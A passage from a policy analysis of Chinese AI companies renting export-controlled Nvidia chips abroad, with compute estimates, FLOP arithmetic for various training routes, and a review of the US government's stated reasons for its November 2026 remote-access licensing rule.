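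Prosecutors have gone further in a separate Singapore case, charging five people and six companies, none of them Megaspeed. The case concerns Aperia International, which sold 917 servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips to two other companies between May 2024 and February 2025. In the United States, the government has charged 17 people in six cases with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. These are allegations of diversion, so we can learn little from them about how much Chinese companies rent.

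### Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

The US government has publicly accused one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of using Blackwell chips abroad. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote on X that the Beijing company, which makes the Kimi models, had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used other GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* nor Hamit's (2026) *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* reports that he named a data center or gave a number of chips. Moonshot did not respond publicly at the time.

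Kratsios made separate allegations about acquisition and access. Under the October 2023 rule, the acquisition would probably have been illegal without a license, but access to someone else's servers in Thailand mostly would not have been. The word "likely" suggests that the government was inferring what Moonshot did with them.

In November, CNBC reported, citing four people, that Moonshot had discussed renting Blackwell chips in Europe. Two of the people said the company wanted chips for inference, and one also knew of interest in training, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. The talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more chips. One source described a proposed upfront payment 30 to 50 percent higher than a non-Chinese customer would make, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). The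 cloud companies and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States banned such deals. No source said that Moonshot had reached an agreement.

Bloomberg found a rental deal that may have involved diverting chips to China. Documents filed with regulators in Beijing recorded contracts from August 2026 under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The documents listed the servers' location as China, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports. If so, exporting them there would have required a license that the US government was unlikely to grant. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and the documents no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked about them.

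DeepSeek, whose cheap models surprised Silicon Valley in early 2025, may be an exception to the general pattern. Sources told the Financial Times that it trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips bought before the export bans and increasingly with help from Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker. But in June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was trying to get remote access to US chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and had tried to use shell companies there. The official would not say whether it had succeeded, according to Asia Financial's *DeepSeek Sharing User Data With China Military, Intelligence*.

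The Information later reported that DeepSeek had several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the report, as relayed by International Business Times' *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, people installed the servers in Southeast Asia, waited for Nvidia and its partners to check them, and then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called the idea "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to support it.

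### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The best public estimates suggest that by early 2026 Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad equivalent to about a million H100s, somewhat more than a third of all the computing power available to them. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the exact total, and the cloud companies may not know it either.

The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A B200, for example, counts as about 2.5. For each source of chips, the table gives ChinaTalk's central estimate and the range in which it thinks the true figure probably lies.

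| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| All sources | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, renting adds about 56 percent to what Chinese companies have at home. The rental figure is also the least certain, according to ChinaTalk. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this 200,000 times. The unknowns include a multiplier for undiscovered rentals and the sizes of specific clusters abroad, the largest of which is a joint project by ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The result therefore depends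 heavily on judgments about which ranges are plausible.

INF Tech's 2,304 chips, the 36,000 planned for ByteDance with Aolani and the 15,000 in the Datasection contracts amount to about 133,000 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. That is only 13 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million, and some of those chips were not yet running. Megaspeed and the Johor cluster would add to the total, but most of the estimated capacity is in chips that no one has publicly matched to a particular tenant with a reliable count.

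King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, reaches a similar figure by a different method. Her lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total reported by journalists and company documents. For the upper bound, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, chips at companies that don't rent them out, and chips that the leading American AI developers use. That leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent, and Chinese companies could reach that number only if they rented practically all of them. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

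ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, based on how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its author, who had not seen the first result, also arrived at 2.8 million for all sources. He calls his method less precise and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The agreement makes the total slightly more credible, but it doesn't confirm how much is rented.

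Estimates of the computing power China owns exclude what it rents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A million rented H100-equivalents would add roughly another 5 percent. Smuggling separately adds to China's domestic stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's figure, but the two ranges overlap heavily. Rental is probably larger than smuggling, but the evidence does not rule out the reverse.

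Before the November 2026 rule, rental also seemed likely to grow. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity under construction in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. The New York Times reported on one such data center, A201, which was due to open in Malaysia in 2027 and serve a large Chinese technology company.

### Why they rent, and what for

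The first reason is that Nvidia's chips are better. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100 and less than a third as fast as a B200, and it is uncertain whether Huawei's chips perform as advertised. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200. It is good at running models but much less suitable for training them.

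Companies in China also could not get enough chips of any kind. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* argues that shortages of computing power are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry. The Financial Times's sources said that training abroad increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20. Renting abroad was a way around Chinese policy as well as American policy. Washington later allowed sales of the H200, but Beijing blocked imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

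The third reason is cost, at least compared with smuggled chips. The filings on Moonshot valued each B300 server at 13.5 million yuan, or about $2 million. Bloomberg calculated that this was roughly 350 percent above the going US rate, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Datasection agreed in May 2026 to pay $325 million for 635 servers with eight B300s each, or about $512,000 per server. A Chinese company that paid a European provider 50 percent more upfront would probably still get a better deal than one that bought on the black market.

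The reported uses of the chips are mostly ordinary. Alibaba and ByteDance train general-purpose language models abroad and use Southeast Asian data centers to sell cloud services to customers outside China. INF Tech works on finance and health. Moonshot had so many users in July 2026 that it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions, so its interest in chips for inference is plausible. These descriptions come largely from the companies or from people involved in the deals, and a cloud provider that rents out bare machines usually cannot check them.

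Chinese law does not allow companies to move private data out of the country, so a developer adapting a model to a Shanghai bank's customer records has to train it in China. Many companies also use Chinese chips to answer users' questions, since inference is less demanding than training. Other data does leave the country. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* mentions reports of Chinese companies flying hard drives to Malaysia in suitcases to train models on rented servers there.

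ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a single large cluster, because the chips exchange results inside the building and a fraction of a second's delay in an engineer's commands from Beijing hardly matters. A reader of the article raised a similar objection. Latency would matter if a company tried to combine clusters in several countries into one training run, so the million H100-equivalents should not be treated as a single cluster.

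### Nvidia's 50 percent limit

Nvidia defended these rentals for years, but in 2026 it reportedly began to limit them. CNBC reported on 17 November that Nvidia had told customers it would not sell to those that rent more than 50 percent of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to Mint. It had also warned them that the Remote Access Security Act could expose Nvidia and its customers to legal action if it passed. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). But the Financial Times had similarly reported about two weeks earlier that Nvidia asked cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers.

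The difference between chips and services could matter to a provider near the limit. Neither report explains how Nvidia would check compliance. The limit is also a share of each provider's business, so it does not cap the total amount rented. A cloud company with 100,000 Blackwell chips could rent 49,000 of them to ByteDance, more than the whole Aolani plan, and still buy from Nvidia.

Companies that built their business around one Chinese tenant have the most to lose. About 90 percent of Datasection's revenue in the year to March 2026 came through the intermediary for its unnamed customer. If that customer is Tencent, and its share of the chips is close to its share of the revenue, Datasection would have to find many other tenants before Nvidia would sell it more chips.

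## What could be trained on a rented cluster?

A cluster just large enough to require a license under the November 2026 rule could train a model using as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model from December 2024, in four to five months. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 on the same cluster would take decades. But adapting an existing model takes far less computation, sometimes only a few dozen chips for a few days. How much a limit on rented chips matters therefore depends on whether a developer would train a dangerous model from scratch or adapt an existing one.

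### From chips to FLOP

A cluster's aggregate TPP converts into the amount of training it can do:

total FLOP = (aggregate TPP / 16) × 10^12 × utilization × seconds

Dividing by 16 gives the cluster's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, in trillions of operations per second. Multiplying by 10^12 converts this to operations per second. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips reach after losing time to crashes and to waiting for data from memory or from each other.

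The two examples below assume 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Ninety days is a realistic length for a large run, since OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4 (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

The first cluster is exactly at the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, which National Law Review converts to about 758 H100s:

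(12,000,000 / 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second consists of 32 GB200 racks, as many as INF Tech rented in Jakarta, with about 83 million TPP:

(82,944,000 / 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula works for chips that run half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, like the H100 and the B200. It probably overstates how fast the newer B300 can train models. National Law Review lists the B300's TPP as 50 percent higher than the B200's, but the increase seems to come from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them.

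The 40 percent can be checked against DeepSeek's own figures. A common rule estimates the FLOP of a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) *C3P* (2026), a paper on models of bacterial genes, uses the same rule. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts, so the calculation uses 37 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and gets a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24.

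This main stage of training took DeepSeek 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but practically the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, or 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, even though DeepSeek did much of the work in the faster 8-bit format. For xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimates of 246 million H100-hours and the total FLOP imply a utilization of about 57 percent, but Epoch AI warns that both estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI. So 40 percent is a fair assumption for an experienced team, though perhaps generous for one without DeepSeek's engineering skill.

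### Comparison with known models

The table shows how long each cluster would take to repeat some well-known training runs at 40 percent utilization. The FLOP estimates for Grok 4, Doubao-pro and GPT-4 are Epoch AI's. The other two are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and the figures for Qwen3 are from *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025).

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Time on 758 H100s | Time on 32 GB200 racks |
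|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 7.6 years |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 140 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years | 117 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days | 18 days |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 3.0 × 10^24 | 117 days | 17 days |

If the H100s ran only as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips did, the DeepSeek-V3 run would take them about 150 days.

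Neither cluster could train a model like Grok 4 in a useful time, but the largest reported rental plan could come close. Aolani planned to install 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in Malaysia. If ByteDance used all of them for one job, they could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is half the total for Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. According to the same summary, training computation for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a cluster of a fixed size falls behind quickly.

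The newest Chinese models seem to be between these extremes. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched published model weights for numerical traces of the chips that created them, and found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the group estimated that two of the models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. It priced some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, or about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 3,000 to 4,000 chips. By the formula above, a cluster of that size would perform 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in two to three months, about as much as it took to train GPT-4.

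These are estimates based on the size of the models and the likely amount of training data. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that the traces are evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips did the training. The traces also can't show whether a company rented the chips or had them smuggled.

### More ability from the same computation

A company that uses as much computation today as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 will get a much better model, because developers have found ways to get more out of each operation since GPT-4's release in March 2023. The older models in the table are therefore useful only for comparing amounts of computation.

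DeepSeek says that DeepSeek-V3, for example, performs about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training those two models took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. The true ratio could easily be five or twenty, but an error of that size would not remove the gap.

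Part of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about eighteen times as much computation. DeepSeek also saved by training V3 partly on reasoning produced by one of its R1 models, and the published total for V3 does not include R1's training.

American developers have also reduced the computation they use for training. GPT-5 took less to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had previously increased training computation about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says this growth paused because companies had run short of chips and researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model than making the initial training run bigger. Epoch AI expects the growth to resume.

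This means that the most capable model a company can train just below the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP will keep improving, even if the threshold never changes. For the same reason, any estimate of the FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous is unlikely to stay accurate for long.

### Training a general model from the start

A developer could get a dangerous model in at least four ways, which differ in computation by a factor of more than 10,000. Training a general-purpose model from scratch requires the most computation. The developer doesn't need to aim at weapons or hacking, because a model that becomes good enough at science and programming in general might also become good at their harmful uses.

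On the figures above, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training one at the frontier takes 5 × 10^26 or more. The final training run is also only part of the cost. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million assuming $2 per hour, excludes all its earlier research and its experiments with different designs and data. A newcomer would have to do much of that work itself.

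Training from the start also requires a large number of chips in one place, and Chinese companies have fewer large clusters at home than their total stock of chips suggests. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that they rent about a fifth of all their computing power, down from its April estimate of more than a third. But it estimated that they rent a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Chinese developers rely on Nvidia chips especially for the intensive early stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Industry insiders cited in the article expect other clusters big enough to train new models to be hard to find.

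### Further training of an open-weight model

A developer can avoid nearly all of that computation by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, sixteen times what the threshold cluster could do in 90 days. Further training on a much smaller amount of specialized material can then teach the model new skills or change how it responds to requests.

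Further training follows the same 6 × parameters × tokens rule but uses far fewer tokens. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on another 100 billion tokens, which is a lot for a narrow subject, would take about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The threshold cluster could finish that in 21 hours.

The amount can be smaller still. DeepSeek's final stage of training, which turned the raw model into a usable assistant, took only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total. On 64 H100s that would be a little over three days. A cluster of 64 H100s has a TPP of about one million, a twelfth of the rule's threshold. (A developer can't reduce the number of chips indefinitely, because a model this large has to fit in their memory.)

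That 5,000 hours understates the computation involved, since V3 got some of its reasoning ability from R1. It still shows that changing what a model does can take little computation. Whether the same amount would make a harmless model dangerous would depend on what the model already knew and on the quality of the new material.

### Reinforcement learning on a narrow task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works best on tasks that a computer can score, such as finding software flaws, where a program can often check whether a reported flaw is real.

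The computation depends on the number and length of the attempts. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters makes 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens in total. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. The total is 8 × 37 billion × 100 billion, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about 1 percent of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

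At 40 percent utilization, the threshold cluster could do this in little more than a day. In practice it would take longer, because a model generates tokens one after another and the chips spend most of the time fetching weights from memory. At 5 percent utilization, the run would take nine days. Scoring would lengthen the run but add little to the TPP, since ordinary processors can do most of it.

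These round numbers only indicate the scale. A developer could run a hundred times as many attempts, which would take about as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. Companies that use reinforcement learning to improve a model across many subjects at once may well use that much. Training a narrow skill takes less, provided that the starting model already succeeds occasionally and so has successes to learn from.

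### Training a biological model

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They predict the next letter of a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Scientists use them to study genes or design new ones.

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. Its biggest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA, according to *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*. By the usual rule, training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the threshold cluster 86 days. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, would take about four days. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP and found none in biology, so even the largest publicly known biological models were then well below GPT-4 in training compute.

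Smaller models can do as well as larger ones on a narrow problem. *C3P* compared several models' ability to recognize which bacterial genes share the same controls. PromoGen2, which has 149 million parameters, scored about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The researchers left out the 40-billion-parameter version because they lacked the computing power. This is ordinary research on bacteria, but it suggests that a biological model's size is a poor guide to its usefulness for a particular purpose.

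### Where a limit on chips matters most

Chip controls can be most effective against general-purpose models trained from scratch. Training one takes at least hundreds of chips running for months, and keeping up with the frontier takes tens of thousands. Large clusters are also easier to detect, because they need a lot of electricity and hardware from a single supplier.

They can do much less about the other three. The examples of further training and reinforcement learning would each occupy the threshold cluster for days at most, so a smaller cluster could do the same work in weeks. Chinese companies also have plenty of chips at home for jobs of this size. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate put Chinese-made chips alone at the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s, more than a thousand times the threshold, which would be enough even if Huawei's chips proved much less efficient than advertised. Training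 a biological model as large as Evo 2 is an intermediate case because it would occupy 758 H100s for almost three months, but a smaller biological model would require hardly any renting abroad.

The routes are connected, though, because further training and reinforcement learning usually work better on a stronger starting model, which someone has to train first. If chip controls slowed the Chinese developers that publish their weights, the best open-weight models available for adaptation next year might be weaker than they would otherwise be. The controls can't affect models that are already public, and they don't stop developers outside China from publishing new ones.

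### Running many copies

Running a model also takes chips, and the number depends on how many copies run at once. A single copy of DeepSeek-V3 needs enough chips to hold its weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That is slightly more than the memory of one eight-chip H100 server, so two servers would be enough.

An automated cyberattack could need far more if the attacker wanted to probe thousands of systems at the same time. At 2 FLOP per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it generates. If the threshold cluster ran at 5 percent utilization, it would produce about 500,000 tokens per second. Assuming that each copy generates 50 tokens per second, that is 10,000 copies working around the clock. (They would not be separate copies in memory, since many conversations can share one set of weights.)

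Rented capacity could therefore matter for an attack even if the attacker had downloaded a model instead of training one. It matters much less for a weapons program with a few scientists, who could work with a handful of copies of a model running on chips in their own building.

Large AI developers have to divide their chips in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats research, training and inference as three separate uses of a developer's computing power, and chips that are training a new model can't serve customers at the same time. The balance may change as inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A cluster that can run 10,000 copies of a model today could probably run many more copies of an equally capable one a year from now.

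## Why does the US government say this access should need a license?

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that rented computing power can train and run AI models that support military and intelligence activities threatening the United States. For example, BIS says such models could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction" and advanced conventional weapons. They could also be used for coordinated cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

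All of these are things a military or intelligence service might do. The passage does not mention terrorists or criminals. The phrase "more effective" also suggests a government improving weapons it already has, rather than an amateur building a first one. In much of the public debate about AI and biological weapons, the usual worry is instead a small group that could not have made the weapon without help.

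BIS cites no test, study or incident for this list. It also doesn't explain there what makes a model an "advanced SI model", although the rule's stated purpose is to keep companies from training such models. It says only that the restricted amount of computing power is enough to train or run one. The amount at the rule's threshold is enough for a model like DeepSeek-V3, but not for the largest models of 2025.

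The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives a different reason, which is to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. It does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. In the rule, BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The reasoning is that a company that may not buy a chip should not be able to rent the same chip in another country. That is fair, but it justifies the new rule only if the government had good reasons for the old ones.

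It is also unclear whose reasons these are. According to the press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's advisers on security policy. WilmerHale takes this unusual remark as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the rule to growing concern about AI in hacking and bioweapon design. This is his own interpretation, though a natural one given the rule's list of dangers. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies, but BIS also used it for its chip rules of 2022, 2023 and January 2025, so it is weak evidence of a new emergency.

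### How the reasons have changed since 2022

The first chip controls, in October 2022, were mainly aimed at China's armed forces and police. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* says they were meant to limit China's ability to improve its military and surveillance capabilities. AI was one of several uses for the chips. ChatGPT had not been released, and few people outside the field worried about what a language model might tell someone.

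By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was putting more emphasis on AI models in its argument for the controls. It wrote that controlling the chips was critical for limiting weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of all three. In a press release about the same rules, BIS called the chips "critical for military advantage".

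The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two more rules in January 2025, one day apart. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from "malicious actors" while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The other rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was mostly about chip factories but contains a much fuller statement of the government's case.

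In that statement, BIS says that China wants advanced chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It says large AI models could improve the "design and execution" of weapons of mass destruction, as well as autonomous and conventional weapons. They could also make military decisions faster and more accurate, and help with planning and logistics. BIS also says China could export its surveillance technology and use it to repress people abroad. It says the controls since 2022 are directed at both "state and non-state actors", and the latter could include terrorists and criminals.

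BIS also cites the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2023 for China's military ambitions and the rapid growth of its AI and data analysis. BIS cites no source for the claim that AI models can improve weapons of mass destruction. The assessment came out a month before GPT-4, so it could not have included much about current models.

The dangers listed in the November 2026 rule include cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, which BIS did not mention in its main statement of reasons in January 2025. The list does not include surveillance. Both the rule and the 2025 statement briefly mention weapons of mass destruction.

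Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have argued mostly about legal power. WilmerHale quotes the outgoing Congress describing the bill as a way "to restrict foreign adversaries' ability to access technologies" through the cloud. That description doesn't mention what adversaries might do with the access, whereas the Senate text names weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations.

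### Three reasons and the parts of the rule that fit them

The government's texts tend to combine three aims: preventing misuse that could kill many people or disrupt essential systems, whoever is responsible; denying useful technology to China's military; and keeping a general lead in AI, including in ordinary commercial products.

Export control law encourages this mixing. BIS pointed out in 2023 that, under the Export Control Reform Act, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. A general lead is therefore a security aim under the statute. That aim can also be an argument against controls, because American chipmakers fund research partly from foreign sales.

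The choice of countries fits the military aim best. The rule covers companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries and explains that the reasoning behind the embargo extends to advanced AI chips because they could aid military services. This choice would be odd if the main concern were misuse by anyone, because a criminal group with a front company in an unlisted country could rent the same cluster without triggering the new end-use control.

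The license requirement also applies whatever the customer is computing, with one exception. Above the threshold, a Chinese insurance company training a model to detect fraud needs a license, just as a military contractor does. This breadth makes sense if the aim is a general lead in AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the chip controls since 2022 in similar terms, as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. BIS also may not trust anyone to tell in advance which of these purposes a general-purpose model will serve, since it can serve either.

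The exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each user. BIS exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This fits the aims of preventing misuse and denying the military much better than the aim of keeping a general lead, since recommender systems are commercially valuable to companies like ByteDance. But the exemption is a little hard to reconcile with the rule's inclusion of "weaponized disinformation" in its list of dangers, since a system that decides what millions of people see is presumably relevant to that danger. The exemption would not apply to a model that writes the disinformation, because it covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest existing content.

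BIS will review license applications case by case, so it can approve a harmless project and refuse a dangerous one, as a policy against misuse should allow. By contrast, in 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for sending controlled chips to Chinese companies, a policy better suited to holding China back in general.

Dropping the control on model weights does not fit the aim of preventing misuse, because if a model can help someone make a weapon, its weights are what need to be kept from that person. The practical loss is small, since BIS never enforced the control and it did not cover open-weight models. But a government concerned above all with misuse would probably have tried to fix the control.

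### Military-civil fusion

The military aim depends on a link between Chinese technology companies and China's armed forces. US officials usually point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies, universities and laboratories to contribute to military technology and moving military technology into civilian use. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission led by Xi to coordinate it.

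BIS has used the policy as a ground for sanctions, adding 140 entities to the Entity List in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, BIS said these entities had worked on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, "and/or" had supported the fusion strategy. Because of the "and/or", the announcement alone does not show which of them, if any, had helped the military.

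People disagree about how far the policy binds private companies. Those who think it binds all of them cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. They also cite the party committees inside large companies, and say a company that refused could do little in court. On this view, ByteDance or Moonshot would have to work with the army if asked, whether or not it wanted to.

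Skeptics reply that a duty to assist intelligence agencies is not a general duty to build weapons or hand over models. The fusion policy works largely through contracts, subsidies and easier access to military procurement, and the government would hardly need these incentives if it could order every company to take part. The policy's existence also suggests that Chinese leaders thought the civilian and military sectors were too far apart.

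The Chinese government could very likely compel a particular company to cooperate in an important case, but that doesn't mean every company already works for the military. Whether a company cooperates hardly matters for open-weight models, because the military can download them like anyone else. It matters more for the company's unpublished models, its engineers, and the cluster.

The November 2026 rule applies to a company because of where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether or not the company has military ties. But the exemption for recommender systems shows that BIS does not consider every use of computing power by a Chinese company equally dangerous. A video app could switch its chips from ranking videos to training a model, so BIS requires an exempt system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, according to the definition that WilmerHale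 quotes.

### The misuse argument, premise by premise

No government text sets out the whole argument from renting chips to mass-casualty misuse. It needs at least six premises.

1. *Dangerous abilities depend on large amounts of computation.* Frontier models have come from developers with very large clusters, and BIS says that advanced chips are necessary for military AI because of the processing power it needs. But adapting an existing model takes far less computation.

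2. *Chinese companies cannot get enough computation at home.* The strongest support is ChinaTalk's estimate that they rent a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The strongest doubt comes from the US government's own decisions. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, the agency moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Sales of each product there could reach half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the conditions in Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Beijing then blocked imports of the H200, so the shortage is partly its own choice. (Buyers also had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, so BIS was already attaching conditions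 about renting ten months before the new rule.)

3. *They can get it by renting.* This is the best-supported premise, given the rentals that company accounts and press investigations document. In January 2025, BIS itself listed "accessing datacenters" around the world among the ways in which Chinese companies sought advanced chips. What remains doubtful is how much of the rented capacity is in clusters large enough for a major training run, and how much of it only answers users' questions.

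4. *The resulting models would have dangerous abilities.* Tests of leading models for knowledge of weapons and skill at hacking are the best evidence here, and the rules don't cite any. Even if the tests are sound, a result for one company's model doesn't automatically carry over to another's. Models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ in their training data and in how readily they refuse harmful requests.

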